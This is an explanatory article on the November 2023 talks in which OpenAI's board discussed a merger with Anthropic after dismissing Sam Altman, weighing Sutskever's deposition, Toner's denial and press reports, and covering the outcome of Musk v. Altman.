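# The November 2023 talks on merging OpenAI with Anthropic

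## What were OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2023?

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, held brief talks with the leaders of a rival, Anthropic, about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's leadership in charge. A day or two earlier, on Friday 17 November, they had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The companies did not merge, and Altman had his job back by the following Wednesday. The press reported the approach on 20 November. Fuller detail came only in October 2025, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, answered lawyers' questions under oath in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. Helen Toner, another of the directors, disputes part of his account.

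OpenAI's structure helps explain how four people could consider handing over one of the world's most valuable startups. They considered Anthropic partly because its founders had run much of OpenAI's research until three years before.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In the Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It also said that its first duty was to humanity, and promised to assist a rival project under certain conditions. Euronews (2026) found that OpenAI's April 2026 revision of its principles kept the phrase about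 benefiting all of humanity but put less emphasis on AGI.

Building AGI turned out to need more money than OpenAI had planned for. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while still serving the mission. It therefore created a subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it and earn a return up to a ceiling agreed in advance. For the first investors the ceiling was 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return at most $100 million. Anything above the ceiling went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their money.

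The cap was loose. In a July 2019 email, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, remarked that it was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit. The loose cap did not weaken the nonprofit's control, which was what mattered in November 2023.

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019, agreed to add up to $2 billion in 2021, and invested another $10 billion in January 2023. Despite committing about $13 billion, it had no seat on the board, though it did have a contractual right to approve certain major decisions. The board had "complete, unchecked power" to remove the chief executive, according to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors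 had no say over Sam Altman* noted that the directors were also responsible for deciding if and when OpenAI had reached AGI.

Although the board had final authority, Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley testified that nobody told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found out from screenshots on social media.

### The six directors

In March 2019 the board had eight members. By November 2023 it was down to six, an odd size for the body in charge of a company with a reported value of $80 billion, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* observed. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left, and the remaining directors could not agree on who should replace departed members. They had been fighting for more than a year, according to Willison (2023), in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a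 short note on a New York Times report of the same title. The six were:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre

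Altman and Brockman lost their board seats on 17 November, which left four directors. Sutskever was an OpenAI employee. The other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, were independent and did not work at OpenAI.

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. A majority of the six-member board was four, so the three independent directors could remove Altman only if one of the three insiders joined them, which Sutskever did. He testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That autumn he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo making the case against Altman.

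The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that no one on the board did, but this seems too broad. The 2019 rules let a minority of directors hold stakes, and Sutskever has testified that he owned equity shortly before he left in 2024.

### Why the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a "handful" of colleagues. Amodei's team had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT, and he had set the direction of research jointly with Sutskever. In the announcement, Altman looked forward to years of collaboration and Amodei thanked him. The only hint of disagreement was that the group's new project would probably do less product development and more research.

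The group leaving OpenAI kept growing. Commenters in the online thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* listed Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann among the departures, and said that Amodei's sister Daniela, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell had left between December and February. Most of the group went to Anthropic, which the Amodeis and several of these colleagues founded in January 2021. Dario became its chief executive and Daniela its president.

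Later accounts of the split are much less friendly. The fullest is by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal, whose 2026 article To Vima republished. They report that Anthropic's founders cite safety as the reason for the split, and they also describe many quarrels over power and credit.

The safety story starts in 2017, when OpenAI was short of money. An adviser whom Amodei had hired gave a talk about OpenAI as a go-between for AI companies and governments. By this account, the talk gave Brockman the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this close to treason and considered quitting. Kevin Roose of The Atlantic, who interviewed more than 150 people, told a similar story in September 2026, but in his version Brockman and Sutskever together devised an auction among governments. 龙 summarised Roose's findings for a Chinese news site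 in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In December 2017, Roose reported, Amodei wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that the plan would make an arms race worse and ruin OpenAI's moral standing. OpenAI told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country. The parties still disagree about what the plan was, but there is little doubt that it appalled Amodei.

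OpenAI's leaders also quarrelled over power. Hagey and Jin write that in 2018 Dario Amodei agreed to stay on Altman's promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman himself if he did a bad job. When Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Daniela Amodei, one of its two leaders, offered to step down rather than let him in. Dario Amodei also felt that Altman played down his contributions, and was angry at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

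The New York Times reported in November 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes, that Dario Amodei and some fellow researchers had asked the board to push Altman out, and had left OpenAI after failing. It cited three unnamed people familiar with the attempt. Hagey and Jin describe a narrower dispute, in which Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room in early 2020 and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela Amodei fetched her. The executive had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. The two accounts may describe the same episode or separate ones. If the Times report is correct, some of the November 2023 directors had probably already heard Dario Amodei's case against Altman, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever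 were all on the board by 2019.

Accounts also differ on the terms on which Amodei would have stayed. According to the Journal, Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him not to leave. Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Sutskever described harsher terms in his memo on Altman. He wrote that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for not taking a firm position. Asked about this in his deposition (sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial), Sutskever said he did not know the conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they "were not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Sutskever was not a neutral observer, because he was OpenAI's chief scientist and, under the terms he described, Amodei would have been in charge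 of his work. But in both accounts, Amodei would not stay on with Brockman as a colleague.

I doubt that safety and power were separate reasons for Amodei's departure from OpenAI. According to Roose, he complained that the people in charge of OpenAI could not be trusted. For someone who expects AGI to be dangerous, that is a view about both safety and who should be in charge. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, he contrasted "market" companies such as OpenAI, which hope to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which would do safety research and address AGI's wider dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

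### Anthropic in 2023

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It has shareholders and its profits are not capped, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. No nonprofit controls it. Its founders instead created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns no ordinary stake in the business but holds a special class of share for electing directors. In November 2023 the arrangement was only a few months old, and the trust's share of the seats was due to grow in stages. By 2026 it could elect four of the seven directors. Both companies had tried to keep investors from having the final say, but OpenAI had gone much further, because its investors elected no directors.

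Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI, with a few hundred employees at most, compared with about 770 at OpenAI. In September 2023, Amazon had said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had been on the market since March 2023. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had reached 100 million users within two months.

The order of those launches was partly Anthropic's choice. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying that it wanted more safety testing and did not want to set off a race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI learned of the chatbot late that year and that Altman immediately told staff to rush out a competing product. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. A year later, the two companies were open competitors, and the merger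 terms under discussion would have put the smaller company's leaders in charge of the larger one.

### From 17 to 22 November 2023

On the night of Thursday 16 November the board told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she was about to become interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November it dismissed Altman and immediately announced the decision. Microsoft had learned of it in a phone call from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. Brockman lost the chairmanship and his board seat but was supposed to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

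By Saturday 18 November the board was under pressure from several sides. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Investors were pushing for Altman's return. In a meeting that Sutskever described in his deposition but did not date, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. The Verge reported on Saturday that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a deal. That evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and whoever followed him.

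The talks with Anthropic took place that weekend. Sutskever said the proposal came on Saturday or Sunday and was sure it did not come on Monday.

On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had picked to replace Altman, was by then pushing for his return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nadella later confirmed under oath that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion. He called the move "definitely not my preferred thing", but thought it would be worse if the staff all went to a competitor.

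On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in firing Altman, which left the three independent directors isolated. The new chief executive was also threatening to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

They settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman exchanged messages that day with Nadella, Scott and Smith about who might sit on a new board. Microsoft, which had no board seat, turned down at least two of the names. GeekWire quotes Scott's response to one as "Strong strong no". Late that night in California (22 November further east), OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one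 of the four to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Fortune (2023) credited Nadella and other investors with a key role in forcing the board to reverse its decision.

Three years later, Anthropic is a listed company, and its November 2026 share offering valued it at around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes OpenAI as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own offering, which Reuters expected to value the company at around $1 trillion.

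## What evidence is there of the talks?

Most of what the public knows about the talks comes from Ilya Sutskever, who described them in his deposition and confirmed the core of his account before a jury in May 2026. The only earlier accounts were two short news reports from November 2023, both based on unnamed sources. Helen Toner has responded to Sutskever's account in a social media post. OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders on a call, but no emails, minutes or notes of that call seem to have become public.

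### The reports of 20 November 2023

The Information, a subscription technology news site, first reported the story that Monday. Its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo cited one person "with direct knowledge". Journalists normally use that phrase for someone who took part in events or saw them happen. Here that would be one of the four directors, one of a few people at Anthropic or perhaps an adviser. Palazzolo wrote that it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to any serious discussion.

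Reuters reported the talks the same day and credited The Information. Its article, *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, by Dastin and Dugar, cited two people "briefed on the matter". That looser description could cover someone who had heard about the talks from a participant. One of the two may also have been Palazzolo's source, so the reports can't be assumed to have three independent sources. OpenAI declined to comment, and Adam D'Angelo did not immediately respond.

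Nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell which side the sources came from. In both reports, the board made the approach and Dario Amodei turned it down. That account flatters Anthropic, but it would also have suited anyone who wanted the board to look desperate on the day that nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit. The strength of these reports is that their sources spoke within days of the events, before there was any lawsuit that their accounts could affect.

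### How the talks came into Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In Musk v. Altman, he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs.

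None of this obviously involves Anthropic, but the talks came up in the case because of Altman's firing. The magistrate judge handling pretrial disputes over evidence had ruled that the firing was relevant, and at Sutskever's deposition the lawyers argued about how far that ruling went. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, understood it to cover Altman's termination but not the board's process or questions such as where the directors lived. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said it covered "these matters from November 2023".

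Musk's side had good reason to want the firing in the case, since it helped Musk if jurors distrusted Altman and believed that the nonprofit's board had been unable to control him. In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Toner gave Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight" as reasons for the firing. When Altman took the stand, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him on what Sutskever, Mira Murati, Toner and Tasha McCauley had said about his honesty, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse.

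OpenAI had the opposite interest, because if the directors who fired Altman looked careless or too close to a competitor, their opinion of him would count for less. Eddy was representing OpenAI when she asked Sutskever about Anthropic.

### Sutskever's deposition

Lawyers questioned Sutskever on video in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. Eddy turned to Anthropic shortly before she finished her questions at 7:14 p.m. In the published pages, she is the only lawyer who asks about the merger proposal. As CTech pointed out, Sutskever's answers were the first confirmation under oath that the board had considered the proposal.

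Eddy led up to the subject with questions about the directors. She asked whether the process of removing Altman had been correct, and Sutskever said it was rushed because the board was inexperienced. She asked how often Toner and McCauley came to board meetings in person, whether he saw them as experts in AI safety, and about Toner's connections to people at Anthropic. A little later she asked whether any director had received "outreach from Anthropic" that November, and Sutskever said he had heard only speculation. Then she asked whether he knew of a proposal to merge, and he said he did.

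Her questions about the proposal itself were mostly open, such as "Tell me about that", so she was not suggesting answers to him. But she chose the subject and what she asked before it. She also left out questions that a lawyer for Toner would surely have asked, such as what Toner had said on the board's calls.

Only about 30 of the transcript's more than 350 pages are public. Agnolucci marked the whole deposition "attorneys' eyes only" at the start, but excerpts became public about a month later. The passage on Anthropic is within 13 consecutive pages, so it is probably complete. Sutskever may have said more about that weekend in the unreleased pages.

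The reliability of his answers depends on how he knew each thing. He was on the Anthropic call, so he is a direct witness to who spoke and to his own reaction. He had learned of the proposal secondhand, from Toner, on an earlier call among the directors, and he said he did not know which side had reached out first. He could not name everyone on the Anthropic call. He recalled that practical obstacles ended the talks, but he did not know what they were. He was also describing a weekend almost two years earlier. These admitted gaps make it less likely that he was reciting a prepared story, but they also leave his account short on detail.

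Sutskever's 52-page memo is a reason to be somewhat careful with what he knew only second-hand. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he admitted that he had not checked several of her stories with the people they concerned.

At the deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and Agnolucci told him not to say how large it was. At the trial, he said it was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. If Musk had succeeded in unwinding the for-profit company, that stake might have lost much of its value. Sutskever thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, though he had seen no bills. He said he didn't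 know "who else it would be". He was also running Safe Superintelligence, an AI company he launched in 2024 that competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sutskever's shares in OpenAI gave him a reason to help its defence, yet much of what he said hurt it. He stood by his view at the time that Altman had lied and that the board should dismiss him. When he described the talks, his reputation may have mattered more to him than his shares. He had changed sides within days of voting to fire Altman. In his account, he is the only director who plainly did not want the merger, which separates him from colleagues whom most of OpenAI's staff had come to resent. Toner disputes this point.

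### Toner's reply and the trial

Toner responded on X in November 2025, soon after the excerpts came out. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post, in which she denied making the Anthropic call happen and disputed that the other directors had supported a merger. She did not deny that there was a call, so two of the four directors agree that it took place, even though they were on opposite sides by the end of that week in 2023.

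The post is two sentences long, and Toner was not under oath when she wrote it. She had a stake in the matter, since Sutskever had just named her as the director most in favour of handing OpenAI to a rival. But she was in a good position to know whether she had set up the call, and Sutskever had said that he was not.

The court unsealed more evidence from the lawsuit in January 2026. The Verge (2026) picked out some of the evidence that had emerged before the trial, including emails between Altman and Sutskever, entries from Brockman's diary and texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. None of those items concerns the talks.

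On 6 and 7 May 2026 the jury watched recorded depositions by Toner and McCauley. These are better evidence than a social media post, because both women were under oath and answering lawyers' questions, but the parts that reached the press were about Altman. Toner said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. Molo told Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". KTVU reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts, a caution that also applies to Eddy's questions.

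Sutskever testified in person on Monday 11 May. Reuters reported that he confirmed that, after Altman's removal, the remaining directors met with Anthropic about a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership. He told the court that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company. This was milder wording than the "very unhappy" of his deposition, but his position was the same. Reuters did not report whether anyone put Toner's denial to him.

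He also said that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff. He was therefore not following everything happening around the board. His live testimony is useful mainly because he repeated the core of his account in open court, six months after Toner had publicly called part of it false, but it is not a second source for that account.

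### Errors in later accounts

Several popular summaries of the deposition do not match the transcript. Aigazine, citing a report by someone called Chubby, wrote that Sutskever "shut it down". He testified that he opposed the merger, but not that he stopped it. As he remembered it, Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the proposal went no further. Aigazine also wrote that he argued OpenAI's focus on profit clashed with Anthropic's focus on safety, but he makes no such argument in the published pages. Asked why he was against merging, he said, "I just didn't want to." The article quotes him as citing "practical and governance obstacles", but the words "and governance" are not in the published answer.

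Marketing AI Institute incorrectly wrote that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. He said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. He did not definitely remember any director advocating a merger, and recalled only that Toner seemed the most supportive. The article also quotes him describing "deep mistrust" among OpenAI's leaders, but the published excerpts do not contain that phrase. It presents the deposition as showing how close the companies came to merging, but Sutskever said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

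Some of the better reporting slightly misrepresents Sutskever's deposition. In the week it became public, The Information wrote that Anthropic "initially expressed 'excitement'" about a merger, and Marketing AI Institute used almost the same words. "Initially" suggests that Anthropic later became less keen, but Sutskever mentioned the excitement and the practical challenges in the same sentence, about a single call.

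### The verdict

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late on both his main claims. These were breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had made gains they were not entitled to keep. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. The claim against Microsoft failed as a result.

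The jury had to answer only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that once jurors decided a claim was late, they had to skip the questions about wrongdoing. MLex therefore overstated the result when it described a verdict that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "did not breach" a charitable trust. The Daily Journal headline, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), is accurate.

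No court has made a finding about the talks. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates. All three fall more than a year before the board fired Altman, so jurors could reach this verdict without deciding what happened that weekend or choosing between Sutskever's account and Toner's.

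Musk said at once that he would appeal, but no appeal in this case appears to be pending. Part of his lawsuit is unresolved, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to finish before appealing. On 19 May he asked for an exception under Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge enter final judgment on some claims early. According to Mondaq, Gonzalez Rogers had not entered that judgment by 10 August 2026, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

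Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one. Musk's company xAI has gone to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, over a separate trade secrets lawsuit. His companies also have an antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, set for trial on 15 March 2027.

The rest of Musk v. Altman mostly concerns antitrust claims that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing them. OpenAI also has counterclaims. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about Musk's remaining claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, although Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, thought the claims could still get a hearing. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Mediation is confidential, and the antitrust claims do not depend on what the directors said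 to Anthropic, so neither is likely to establish whose account of the talks is right.

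## Who approached whom, and what was proposed?

OpenAI's board and Anthropic were in contact about a merger by Sunday 19 November 2023. The press reported the next day that the board had approached Dario Amodei. Sutskever, who first heard of the merger proposal from Toner, testified that he did not know who had contacted whom. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the press reports are mainly about a job offer to Amodei, while Sutskever described a plan to merge the companies.

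### The first contact

Neither Dastin and Dugar at Reuters nor Palazzolo at The Information named the director who approached Amodei. The directors may have agreed on the plan and then contacted Amodei, or one of them may have spoken to Anthropic first and told the others afterwards. Sutskever's account is closer to the second version.

Sutskever said that he did not know who had made the first contact, and immediately afterwards that "they reached out with a proposal to be merged with OpenAI" and to take over its leadership. "They" has to mean Anthropic, since OpenAI could not merge with itself. Taken literally, the two statements are compatible, because Toner could, for instance, have called Amodei about the vacancy and Amodei could then have proposed a merger.

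I doubt he meant this. Moments earlier he had told Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, that he had heard only speculation about Anthropic contacting a director. If he had known that Anthropic proposed the merger, he would have had something definitive to tell her. He was probably describing what the proposal contained and chose his verb carelessly. Eddy did not ask him to clarify, and next asked, "When was that?" Reuters' account of his trial testimony also leaves open whose idea the merger was.

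The sources do not conflict on who made first contact, because the 2023 reports named the board and Sutskever did not know. They conflict on who thought of the merger only if Sutskever's "they" was deliberate. Palazzolo wrote that the board raised a merger "as part of an effort to persuade [Amodei] to replace Sam Altman as CEO". In her version, the idea came from OpenAI's side.

Sutskever considered only Toner and Anthropic as possible initiators, and Toner has denied making the Anthropic call happen. If she and the 2023 reports are both right, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley or a go-between may have made the approach, or Toner may have spoken to someone at Anthropic without setting up the later call.

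OpenAI's board probably made the first approach, because it had a vacancy to fill and approached at least three other people about the job that weekend. It is much less clear who first suggested a merger.

### The calls and their dates

Sutskever's account implies at least three conversations:

1. A first contact between someone on OpenAI's side and someone at Anthropic. Sutskever did not witness it, but Toner must have learned of the proposal somehow before she could report it.
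2. A call among the directors, on which Toner told the others about the proposal.
3. The Anthropic call, which Sutskever joined.

He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei being on the call with Anthropic, along with at least one other person from Anthropic and "possibly more". He did not list who took part for OpenAI. Eddy asked what the other directors thought of the merger, but not which of them were on the call, so it is unclear whether all four joined. He did not mention any lawyers or bankers, or anyone from Microsoft.

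When asked for the date, Sutskever first said Saturday. Eddy suggested 18 November, and Sutskever replied, "That must be the day." He then said it could have been Saturday or Sunday, but not Monday. He gave no time of day and did not say whether the two calls he described were on the same day.

Palazzolo's Monday article supports his account. She wrote that she had learned of the approach "last night", so the board had approached Amodei and someone had told her about it by Sunday night.

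Toner has also spoken about the talks under oath. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported on its second day that, according to her recorded testimony, the board had discussed both a merger with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an AI-generated summary of an AOL.com article, has more detail. According to the summary, Toner described a late-night call about a merger under which Amodei would have led OpenAI, and said the company's entire executive team was threatening to resign at the time. Such a summary is weak evidence, but parts of it match what reporters heard in court, including Toner's remark about difficult options and Mira Murati's statement that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", which Robertson, Lopatto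 and Field (2026) also reported.

Vocolife does not date the late-night call or make clear whether anyone from Anthropic was on it. If it was one of the two calls that Sutskever described, late on Saturday seems the best guess. A call that ran past midnight would explain why he hesitated between Saturday and Sunday. The Information (2023) had already reported, at 3:47 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday, that investors were trying to get Altman reinstated. A Saturday call would also have left the board most of Sunday to find someone else. But Sunday and the early hours of Saturday are also possible.

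### A job, a merger or a takeover

News coverage of the talks tends to conflate three ideas: hiring Amodei as chief executive, merging the two companies, and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

The board could have hired Amodei on its own authority, as it did Murati and then Emmett Shear. It would have needed only his consent, and Anthropic could have carried on under someone else. But a merger would have needed the agreement of Anthropic's board and presumably of its shareholders. Microsoft might also have had a say, through its right to approve some major decisions at OpenAI.

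Anthropic's leaders could have taken charge without a merger if the Amodeis and some of their co-founders had returned to OpenAI as employees. A merger could also have left OpenAI's managers in charge.

The main accounts cover different parts of this:

| Account | Amodei as chief executive | Merger | Anthropic's leaders in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dastin and Dugar, November 2023 | Yes | Yes, "potentially" | Not mentioned |
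| The Information, November 2023 | Yes, as the aim | Yes, to help persuade him | Not mentioned |
| Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Toner's testimony, reported by Field and Lopatto, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

Dastin and Dugar wrote that Amodei declined "on both fronts", which suggests that he could have accepted the job without the merger. Palazzolo described the job and the merger as more like a package. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*, which summarised The Information's reporting, said the aim was to make Amodei chief executive and that he refused because of his position at Anthropic.

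A job offer may have become a merger proposal because a merger would have let Amodei run OpenAI without leaving Anthropic. Either side could have thought of that. No source describes the talks developing this way, but it would fit the 2023 reports and Sutskever's testimony, including his odd use of "they".

In the published pages of his deposition, Sutskever did not say that Amodei would have become chief executive. Anthropic taking over OpenAI's "leadership" can naturally be read that way, but Sutskever may have meant a group of executives. When the deposition came out, The Information wrote that a deal would have "potentially" put Amodei in charge.

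He also did not say whether "leadership" included seats on the board. If the four directors who had just dismissed Altman had stayed, Amodei would have reported to them, and a majority of them could have dismissed him too. If Anthropic's leaders had taken the board seats as well, they would have controlled the nonprofit and, through it, the whole company.

Toner's testimony is similarly ambiguous. In Field and Lopatto's report, her remark about "an option worth considering" immediately follows mentions of both the merger and the idea of Amodei as chief executive, so she could have meant either or both. Vocolife took her to mean a merger with Amodei in charge.

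### The terms

None of these accounts gives a price. The Decoder put OpenAI's value at $80 billion to $90 billion and said Anthropic had recently sought a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. In an all-share merger at those values, Anthropic's owners would have held about 18% to 27% of the combined company, although Anthropic's leaders would have run it. But those figures were out of date by the weekend of the talks, because much of OpenAI's value depended on staff who were threatening to leave. Anthropic could therefore have asked for much more.

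The legal form is also unknown. One company could have bought the other, or both could have moved under a new parent. OpenAI capped its investors' profits and Anthropic did not, so a merged company would have had to keep both sets of rules or persuade one group of investors to change theirs. The Decoder wrote that Google and Amazon had stakes of up to $6 billion in Anthropic and that this would complicate a merger for Microsoft. The merger would have left Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which compete in AI, all invested in the same developer.

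The biggest gap in the accounts is what would have happened to OpenAI's nonprofit. Its directors might have kept control of the company and brought Anthropic under the nonprofit too, which would have enlarged the organisation responsible for OpenAI's mission. Or they might have given up control, which could have ended the nonprofit's role in building AGI. Sutskever's account is compatible with either. The accounts also don't cover what would have happened to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

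The two sides may never have discussed any of this, since the talks were so brief and Sutskever described only one call with Anthropic.

### The search for a chief executive

The board had not planned to look for an outsider that weekend. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the document dismissing Altman also named Murati interim chief executive. All four directors signed it on 16 November. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) describes her time in the job as "blink-and-you-missed-it".

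Toner and Murati blamed each other for this. Toner testified that Murati did not want to stay on unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling staff how much her own complaints had contributed to Altman's removal. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati said the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process. She wanted Altman back. According to Vocolife, McCauley said Murati got cold feet after employees revolted.

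Vocolife says Murati's reluctance pushed the board to consider more extreme options, including the merger. This makes sense because once Murati would not do the job, the directors needed a chief executive immediately, at a company whose senior staff mostly wanted the old one back.

Palazzolo counted four executives whom the board had approached about the job:

- Dario Amodei
- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code
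- Alex Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers
- Emmett Shear, who accepted

She did not say in what order they were approached, but The Decoder wrote that the board turned to Friedman and Wang after Amodei refused, and then settled on Shear. If so, Amodei was the first choice among the outsiders, and the board must have approached him early enough to try the other three before Sunday night. That timing would fit Sutskever's first answer, which was Saturday.

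Amodei was the only one of the four who ran a direct competitor, and the only one for whom these reports mention a merger. The Decoder described the job that Friedman and Wang turned down as interim, and Shear's was too, but the reports about Amodei refer simply to replacing Altman. A temporary post would have been an odd offer to someone running his own company, and a merger could hardly be temporary. The directors may have hoped to make Amodei the permanent successor and looked for an interim one only when that failed.

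Palazzolo thought the OpenAI board's interest in Dario Amodei made sense, given the disagreements over AI safety before Altman's removal. Amodei was also the only one of the four candidates who had worked at OpenAI, though he had old quarrels with people still there.

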